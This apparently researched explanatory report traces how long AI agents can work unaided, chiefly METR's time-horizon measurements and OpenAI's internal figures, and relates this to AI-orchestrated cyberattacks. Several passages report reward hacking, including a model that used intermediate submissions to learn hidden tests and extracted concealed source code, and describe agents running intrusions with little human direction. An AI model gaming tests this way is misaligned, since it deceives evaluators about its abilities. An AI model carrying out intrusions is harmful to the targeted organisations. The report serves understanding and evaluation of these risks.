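# The Growth of AI Agents' Autonomy Since 2024 and What It Means for AI-Orchestrated Cyberattacks

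## What is an AI agent, and when is a cyberattack orchestrated by AI?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each step based on the result of the last. A chatbot answers a question and then waits for the next one, whereas an agent asked to fix a faulty program opens files, changes code and runs tests until the program works or something stops it. Since 2024, the length of the tasks that leading models can finish without help has doubled every few months. Over the same period, hackers have begun to use agents for parts of their work. An attack counts as AI-orchestrated when agents plan and carry out most of its steps, while people choose the targets and at most approve key decisions.

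### The loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or reach another computer. The software around it adds these abilities by giving the model a list of tools, such as reading a file, searching the web or running a program. To use a tool, the model writes a request. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

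The programmer Simon Willison writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". For example, an agent asked to find out why an online shop has become slow might request the server's log and find one database query that takes nine seconds. It then requests the code behind that query, changes a line and runs the shop's tests. Two of them fail, so it undoes the change and tries another. The agent chooses these steps as it goes, rather than following a sequence someone wrote beforehand.

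Some products sold as agents don't fit that description. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows. Both combine language models with tools, but programmers fix the order of a workflow's steps in advance, whereas in an agent the model directs the process. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can predict how many steps are needed. Breaking into a network is such a problem, because the intruder rarely knows beforehand what is inside.

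The loop is prone to what Anthropic calls compounding errors. An agent that gets each step right 99 times in 100 and never repairs a mistake would finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. If it made one error per thousand steps instead, it would finish about 90% of the time. An agent can achieve the same improvement by noticing and undoing its mistakes, which is why the feedback from each action matters so much.

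An agent may stop because it has finished the job or hit a limit the developer set, or it may pause to ask a person for a decision. Whoever sets up the agent decides when it pauses, and can leave the pauses out.

### Scaffold and token budget

The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools and memory and runs the loop. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "scaffolding", and many developers say "harness". A simple scaffold takes a few lines of code, while an elaborate one runs several copies of a model at once, with one copy dividing the task among the others and combining the results.

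An agentic attack framework is a ready-made scaffold that coordinates several agents through the stages of an intrusion. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The most dangerous attackers in that sample stood out by what they asked the model for, above all help moving through a network they had already entered. Guru and colleagues expect that difference to fade as more attackers ask for the same things. They argue that the most dangerous attackers will then stand out by having built a scaffold that chains the techniques together.

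A scaffold's other main function is managing memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task soon produces more than that. Scaffolds therefore compact the history, replacing older material with a shorter version so that the agent can keep track of what it has already tried.

The token budget is the amount of text, counted in word fragments called tokens, that an agent may read and write on one task. Every turn of the loop uses some of it. Testers limit the budget to keep their tests affordable. Until late 2025 the limit made little difference, because models lost track of the task or failed to recover from a setback long before they reached it.

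That changed with the models of November 2025, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, or a little over five points per doubling. The samples were large enough to show the rise but too small to determine the exact rates, and AISI cautions that the pattern may not hold for all software work.

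At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost AISI only about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular proposes a more informative figure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. An agent that needs twenty attempts at $10 each for one success has a cost per success of $200. As the token budget grows, this figure falls at first, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly into attempts that have already gone wrong. Testing is expensive because evaluators must repeat many tasks many times, an expense that an attacker who needs only one way in does not have.

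### Why 2024 is the starting point

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says the company trained the o1 models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training rewards what works. The method suits verifiable tasks, whose success a computer can check quickly and automatically, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass tests. On a hard mathematics exam for American school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while the full o1 solved 74% with one try at each.

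OpenAI reported that o1 learned to correct its own mistakes and to change its approach when the current one was failing. For agents, these abilities mattered more than the exam score, because a long loop depends on them. Standard ways of connecting models to tools spread at about the same time, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly dates the phase of "reasoning and autonomy" from 2024.

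### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. For attacks on ordinary office networks, the catalogue lists 15 goals, which fit into five stages.

| Stage | What the attacker does | MITRE's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and studying a target | Gathers information and prepares accounts, servers and software | Reconnaissance, resource development |
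| Getting in | Gains a first foothold and runs harmful code there | Initial access, execution |
| Moving through the network | Looks around, steals passwords, gains wider permissions and spreads to other machines | Discovery, credential access, privilege escalation, lateral movement |
| Keeping access | Holds on to the foothold, hides, weakens the defences and stays in contact with the machines | Persistence, stealth, defense impairment, command and control |
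| Taking data or money | Collects and removes data, or damages or blocks systems | Collection, exfiltration, impact |

Real intrusions do not follow the table's stages in order. An attacker who is blocked at the third stage may go back to studying the target, and attackers hide their activity throughout.

Phishing belongs mainly to the second stage. The attacker sends a message that pretends to come from someone the reader trusts, so that the reader gives away a password or opens a harmful file. The other common way to get in is an exploit, which is code or a method that takes advantage of a software flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker knows about it. An n-day is a flaw that the maker has already disclosed or patched but that remains open on many machines because their owners haven't installed the fix.

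Malware is software written to do harm. It usually starts running at the second stage and may then be used in all the later ones to collect passwords, spread to other machines or lock files until the victim pays. A backdoor belongs to the fourth stage. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as an "undocumented way of gaining access" to a computer system. Malware can provide one, and so can an extra user account that nobody has noticed. A backdoor is persistent if it survives restarts, password changes or a partial clean-up.

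The stages also differ in how much an agent can learn from its own actions. It knows at once whether a login worked, but a backdoor that seems well hidden may have been visible to defenders for a week without the agent being able to tell.

### Four steps of AI involvement

ATT&CK records what attackers do, but not who or what decides to do it. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues pointed out that it had no entry for an AI that chains the stages of an attack together by itself. MITRE's October version added techniques that rely on AI (*Updates*, 2026), but each technique is still only one part of an operation.

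Researchers have built several scales to measure autonomy. The review *Defining AI Agents* (2026) covers one that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) sets out six levels for security tools, based on which tasks the tool takes over. At level 2 a language model only helps with planning, at level 3 the tool also scans for weaknesses and exploits them, and at level 5 it is fully autonomous. The paper also warns against mistaking automation for autonomy, because a tool can do a lot of work and still depend on a person to judge the result.

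For following real attacks, four steps are enough. Take an imaginary freight company, and an imaginary criminal who wants its customer records.

1. AI advises. The criminal asks a chatbot to explain the freight company's public job advertisements and what they suggest about its computer systems. The criminal then does everything else by hand.
2. AI does single tasks. The criminal gives an agent a list of employees and gets back a tailored email for each. After reading them, the criminal sends some, waits for a reply and decides what the next task will be.
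3. AI runs most steps while people approve key decisions. The criminal names the company and the goal. Overnight an agent studies the company, gets in and moves from machine to machine. In the morning it reports that it has found the customer records and asks whether to copy them, and the criminal says yes.
4. AI runs unattended. The criminal names the company on Friday evening, starts the agent and goes away for the weekend. By Monday the agent has found the records, judged that they were worth taking and copied them.

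From here on, "step 3" and "step 4" refer to this scale, and an AI-orchestrated attack is one at either step. An operation can be at different steps in different stages. For example, an agent may study the target unattended, then wait for orders before touching anything valuable.

Published reports use "autonomous" more loosely, often for both of the last two steps. Guru and colleagues write of an "autonomous operator" in an espionage operation where a person directed the final removal of the data, which puts the operation at step 3. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* reports that in November 2026 Google's analysts described a system that turned newly released patches into working attacks with no human in the loop. That is step 4, but Google showed only the initial break-in running unattended, and the later stages may have needed a person. The summary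 line of Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), from the same month, refers to a shift "to autonomous attacks" without qualification. But CyberInsider reported that Google's analysts also cautioned that agents which coordinate existing tools, with far less human intervention than before, do not yet amount to fully autonomous hacking. Because the word is used so loosely, a reader has to check who made which decision, and at what stage.

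At the higher steps, the agent must also work for longer without interruption. At step 2 a person checks the result after each task, so the model has to complete only one short task at a time. At step 4 it has to complete all five stages, and one mistake that it fails to notice can end the attack or expose it. A good scaffold makes this easier by dividing the intrusion into short tasks, though some part of the system must still put them in order and recognise when one has failed. Researchers try to measure how much uninterrupted work a model can manage by estimating its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a stated probability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task.

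## How is the length of task an AI can finish alone measured?

Most published time horizons come from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They gave the same tasks to skilled people and AI agents, timed the people, and recorded how often each agent succeeded. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, and a better chance on shorter tasks.

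### Timing people

The first suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six are short tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a script from their names. Another 97 take from one minute to 30 hours, and the last seven are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a financial simulation run 30 times faster. A program scores the result of every task.

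METR timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity who had about five years' experience on average. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asked them to work as fast as they could. A task's length is the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. One very slow worker distorts this mean less than it would an ordinary average. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half.

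Failed attempts don't count, although people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on tasks of a minute or longer. Thomas Kwa explains in a METR (2026) note on the measure's limits that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that accounting for the failures would raise the time horizons by 28 to 47%.

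When nobody has attempted a task, or too few people have succeeded at it, METR has no usable timing and an expert estimates the task's length instead. This applies to 29% of the tasks in the enlarged 2026 suite, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians. Both the timings and the estimates are rough. Alexander Barry calculated in a METR (2026) note on the statistics that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four.

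### Running the agent

METR connects the model to a scaffold and tests the resulting agent on a small set of practice tasks to find and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the full suite, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each run either passes or fails, and where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark from human performance. For instance, on the eight-hour research problems, an agent must match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

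Some agents pass a task without doing the work, for example by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it in the records of the runs using keyword searches, language models and manual checks by staff. Several reviewers then decide whether to change the score of a suspicious run. METR also checks that the token budget was large enough. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

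### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time and a success rate for every task. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the success rate against the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from four hours to eight. The formula is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t is the task's human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the fraction t / h is 1, so p is one half. A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Because some tasks are close variants of one another, METR reduces their weight: each task in a family of four counts half as much as a task with no relatives.

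Turning the formula round gives the task length for any chosen success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1, or one quarter.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is an example. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In minutes, h is 289. Solving 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β) gives β = ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.58. With h and β known, the formula gives a success rate for any task length.

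| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71.5% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

The model's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer. Each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about a third, so the model still has a fair chance on tasks well beyond its 50% horizon and fails on many that are far shorter.

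These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because METR has since revised its estimates. In January 2026 it raised Opus 4.5's 50% horizon to 320 minutes, using a larger suite of tasks. In March it corrected a fitting mistake that had made every curve slightly too flat, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The uncertainty was much larger than either change. METR's original range for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates such a range by drawing tasks and runs at random from its data many times and refitting the curve each time. Kwa wrote of having no idea whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half.

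A predicted success rate of 50% is also an average across tasks, so a model may succeed reliably on some and fail reliably on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The S-shape is an assumption, and it can produce odd results. The curve puts success on very short tasks near 100%, so when a model occasionally fails one, the fitted curve flattens. To show the effect, Barry altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

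Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI agents. A rise in a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore reflects much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

### From time horizons to a doubling time

To measure growth, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's 50% horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line:

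ln h = a + b × d

Here d is the date in days, a is where the line starts and b is its slope. The horizon doubles whenever ln h rises by ln 2, which is about 0.69, so

doubling time = ln 2 / b

The doubling time between two models is the number of days between their releases, multiplied by ln 2 and divided by ln(h₂/h₁), where h₁ and h₂ are the time horizons of the earlier and later model. If one model has a horizon of 30 minutes and another, released 360 days later, has a horizon of 4 hours, the horizon has grown eightfold, which is three doublings of 120 days each. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line through the leading models of 2019 to early 2025 and found a doubling time of 207 days.

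METR fits each model's curve without using the model's release date, so the method does not build in the steady doubling of task length over time.

The doubling time is also more trustworthy than any single horizon, because most errors in the horizons affect all the models in the same way. If the two-hour tasks in the suite happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too high, and the trend line moves up without getting much steeper. When ErnestScribbler treated the human times in several different ways, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 if all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's.

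METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, a bias that test did not rule out. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the slope would also be wrong. Only METR has the data to check this.

### The 50% threshold

In May 2026 METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and alarmed posts spread on social media. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that succeeding half the time is a low bar. He argued that generative AI's main weakness has been its unreliability, which METR's graph of 50% success does not address, and that nobody has data for 95% or 99% success. He also pointed out that the graph covers only software tasks.

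METR does not claim that a model with a horizon of X hours can take over all tasks shorter than that. Kwa writes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR defends the 50% mark on the grounds that it shows the growth as well as a stricter one would. In the original study, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, but they doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but this is an extrapolation.

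Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take a far better task suite. Kwa estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were broken, no model could score 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Extending the existing curve to 99% doesn't give a reliable measurement either. The example curve for Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which mostly reflects the curve's assumed shape.

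Even the 80% horizon depends on how well a model does on very long tasks. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so getting better at those tasks can flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon. This may partly explain why Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% while its 80% horizon, 27 minutes, was no longer than those of older models.

So Marcus is right that the headline number gives little information about reliability. How much that matters depends on the consequences of failure. A hacker who uses an agent to develop an exploit on a private test machine can discard failed attempts and keep one that works. An agent inside a company's network may set off an alarm the first time it fails, so a 50% success rate is poor for that job.

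### What a time horizon does not measure

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for how long an agent can keep running. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, partly because they look up less information and often write a program in one go. An agent with an eight-hour horizon might therefore work for an hour or two.

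The number also doesn't apply to all work of that length. METR's suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. When METR applied the method to other kinds of work, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks a separate time horizon for hacking.

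The human times are also based on newcomers. METR says a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the project would need less. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times. At those ratios, a repair that takes a maintainer ten minutes counts as a task of 50 minutes to 3 hours. An agent's horizon is therefore much shorter than the published figure when measured against an experienced employee. An intruder is usually a newcomer to the network too, so in this respect the measure suits hacking better than office work.

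Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. In a long task, each step depends on earlier ones, as when fixing one bug in a complicated program reveals the next. By the same reasoning, checking ten thousand websites for one known flaw is a short task, while working through a single company's network from the first foothold to the customer records is much closer to a long one.

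### The people and the tasks

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, an essay published by the newsletter Transformer, rejects the measurements altogether, partly because of how METR timed human engineers. The 286 successful timings average about three per task, and METR's staff found the engineers mainly through their own professional contacts. METR also paid by the hour, so slower workers earned more. If the engineers took their time, the tasks and the models' horizons both look longer than they are. However, METR also paid bonuses for finishing quickly, which encouraged faster work.

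Kwa concedes that there are few human timings per task and that top engineers would be faster, but replies that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in individual times barely affect the trend. Adding random errors to the human times hardly changed the results. This answers Witkin's objection about the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler's outside check supports it. But individual horizons could still easily be off by a factor of two. Kwa also reports a concern from a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, that because most of the longest tasks have no measured times, a consistent error in the estimates could have distorted the speed-up that METR saw in 2025.

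Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are artificial, and the evidence for this comes from METR itself. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that nothing in their suite competes with the agent, that the surroundings rarely change unless the agent changes them, and that few tasks penalize a single mistake. They rated the tasks of a minute or longer on 16 kinds of "messiness" common in real work. As Witkin points out, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half.

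Kwa and colleagues answer that performance on the messier and the cleaner tasks improved at similar rates. This again supports the estimated growth rate but leaves the estimated task lengths in doubt. Automatic scoring also overstates agents' success. In a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, its researchers reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' code changes that passed the tests on a well-known benchmark. The gap between measured and real-world performance could be wider for intrusions, because a defended network contains people and software working against the agent.

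Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. Of the 35 task families Witkin could identify in the main part of the suite, 11 had published solutions that may have been in the models' training data. Barry later recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the enlarged suite. Most 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few optimisation problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the model is just very good at optimisation problems like these. The result still shows that a few tasks can greatly change a leading model's measured horizon.

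### When models outgrew the tasks

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails. The first suite soon ran short of such tasks. During 2025 the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks of that length in the suite.

In January 2026, METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. The upper end of the range for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The new mix of tasks also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of the older GPT-4 by 57%. Because estimates fell for old models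 and rose for new ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

The larger suite was adequate for only a few months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, even though no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the suite provides almost no data to determine the upper part of the curve, so the result depends on a few rough time estimates and the assumed S-shape. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

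METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The update added two kinds of task, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The first kind would take people far longer than the tasks in the original suite, and METR estimated how long. The second kind is open-ended and calls for judgement, and success is hard to define or slow to confirm. In one of these open-ended tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

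## How fast has task length grown since 2024, and does the growth show in real work?

In December 2024, a leading AI model had an even chance of finishing a software task that takes a skilled person about 40 minutes. By November 2026, that had risen to 27 hours, more than three working days. Both numbers come from METR's tests, which mostly use tasks that a program can score. Agents have also improved at the everyday work of AI companies, but there they succeed at much shorter tasks, and researchers and forecasters disagree about how fast this gap is closing.

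### The series since 2024

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
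| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable limit |
| Best public models, on newer tasks | November 2026 | up to 27 hours | – |

METR calculated the rows from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026, using its enlarged task suite. Two months later it corrected a fitting mistake that had made recent models' horizons too long, so Lee's April figure for GPT-5 is only about 3 hours. The figures for o1 and Opus 4.6 come from Lee. The last row comes from Kinniment and colleagues, who used newer and harder tasks. A dash means the source gives no range.

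The ranges are too wide to rank neighbouring models. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, for example, could have the same true horizon. The growth is clear over longer gaps, because the top of the range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is below the bottom of the range for GPT-5, which came out six months later.

Near the top of the table, an estimate can depend on a single task. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, then 14.5 hours, to roughly 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers have weeks to spare.

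The series also lacks time horizons for some recent models. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among them on its results page, and warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. In June 2026 it began to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR (2026) reported that the model tried to cheat more often than any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted concealed source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon therefore depended heavily on which runs METR counted as cheating and how it scored them.

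METR has good reason to disallow such runs, since it wants to know whether a model can do the work. But finding a loophole in a test environment is itself a hacking skill, so counting these runs as failures may understate what the model could do for an intruder.

### A shrinking doubling time

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, which multiplies it by about 3.3 in a year. In January 2026 METR found a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months, for models since 2023, which multiplies the horizon by about 7 in a year. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or growth of about 10 times a year.

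These estimates cover different periods and use different tasks. Both affect the result, so the apparent acceleration from one estimate to the next may partly reflect those differences. METR's January calculation shows both effects because it covers three starting dates and two task suites.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
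| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

(For the oldest models, METR reused the original results in the right-hand column.)

The doubling time measured over the whole period since 2019 had not changed. It is shorter only when the slow early years are left out. In 2023, for example, the horizon barely grew. METR estimated it at 3.5 minutes for the March version of GPT-4 and 3.6 minutes for the November version. For models since 2024, METR had already estimated a doubling time of 89 to 109 days, so the November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is no faster. The simplest reading is that growth sped up once, around 2024, and that the horizon has doubled every three to four months since.

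Anyone can check the pace roughly from two rows of the first table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later with 320 minutes. The ratio is 5.33, so

doubling time = 273 × ln 2 / ln 5.33 ≈ 113 days

That is about 3.7 months, close to the November estimate. It falls between METR's two January figures for the enlarged suite, 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023. The difference has two causes.

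One reason the growth estimates differ is the period they cover. The two-point check begins in February 2025, so it misses the fastest growth. On its enlarged task suite, METR measured a time horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and 57 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about nine and a half months later, which is a doubling every 2.7 months. OpenAI released o1-preview in the middle of this period. A trend line fitted from 2024 onwards includes this fast growth, while one fitted from 2023 also includes the flat year before it.

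The other cause is measurement error. METR's line is fitted to 11 leading models, so one odd result moves it only a little, whereas a two-point figure depends entirely on its endpoints. If Claude Opus 4.6 replaces Opus 4.5 as the second point, the doubling time is 3.2 months using METR's central estimate of 12 hours, about five months using the low end of its range (5 hours), and just under two months using the high end (66 hours).

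The same caution applies to the last step in the table, which neither establishes nor rules out a slowdown. The measured horizon rose from 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 in November, little more than one doubling. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 75 hours. But the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the 12 hours may have been too high. If the true value was 5 hours, the bottom of METR's range, it would have grown to about 31 at that rate.

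### Inside OpenAI

METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear end. Office work usually lacks both features, so the better test of the trend is how well agents do the work people give them from their own jobs. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI, which has estimated how often coding agents complete the tasks its researchers give them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that in March 2026 agents completed 23% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

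Success rates differ widely from the average depending on the kind of work. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) give more of OpenAI's rates.

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Share that agents completed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
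| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

A training run is the long computing job in which a model learns from data. Inference and serving code runs the finished model for its users.

OpenAI cautions that the rise since March may partly reflect a change in what researchers delegate. Researchers who learn that agents are good at watching training runs will hand over more of that work, which raises the success rate even if the models stay the same. But researchers who come to trust agents may also give them harder jobs of the same length, which lowers the rate and hides some of the improvement.

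In OpenAI's first set of figures, published in September, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks counted as successful had needed human intervention, as the newsletter The Rundown AI pointed out. The charts also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI changed its method before November and describes the newer rates as work that agents finished on their own.

METR's S-shaped formula can turn these percentages into rough time horizons. If the two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, the middles of their bands on a logarithmic scale, the curve through both March rates has a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The October curve has one of about 2 hours 15 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about five months. Each curve is based on only two points, and the doubts about the percentages apply to this estimate too, but it suggests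 that the growth in METR's tests also occurs in real work, at a somewhat slower pace.

The tasks themselves are far shorter in real work than in METR's tests. In October, OpenAI's researchers had even odds of success when they gave agents tasks of about 2 hours 15 minutes. A month later, the best public models reached 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, roughly 12 times as long. Part of this gap comes from whose time is counted. METR times newcomers, who can need 5 to 18 times as long as people who know the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced researcher, that alone could explain the twelvefold gap.

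### Work that needs judgment

In OpenAI's table, how well agents did does not neatly match whether a computer can check the work. They did well at communication, which has no automatic test, and badly at serving code, which engineers can run and time. The rates also mix tasks of different lengths. Watching a training run may involve many brief checks, while a change to serving code can break something elsewhere in a large system.

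The division is clearer in METR's November update, where models did well on verifiable tasks and poorly on open-ended ones. The likely reason, according to Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when nobody can define success or when confirming it takes a long time, as with choosing a new research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

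OpenAI's own researchers told the company that agents have a similar weakness. They said agents lack "research taste", a sense of which ideas deserve a test, and that some apparently finished work needs close checking. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that this human lead would last.

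Quick feedback doesn't guarantee success either. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tested agents on a real public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It gave six models the same problem, starting from the March 2026 record, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run.

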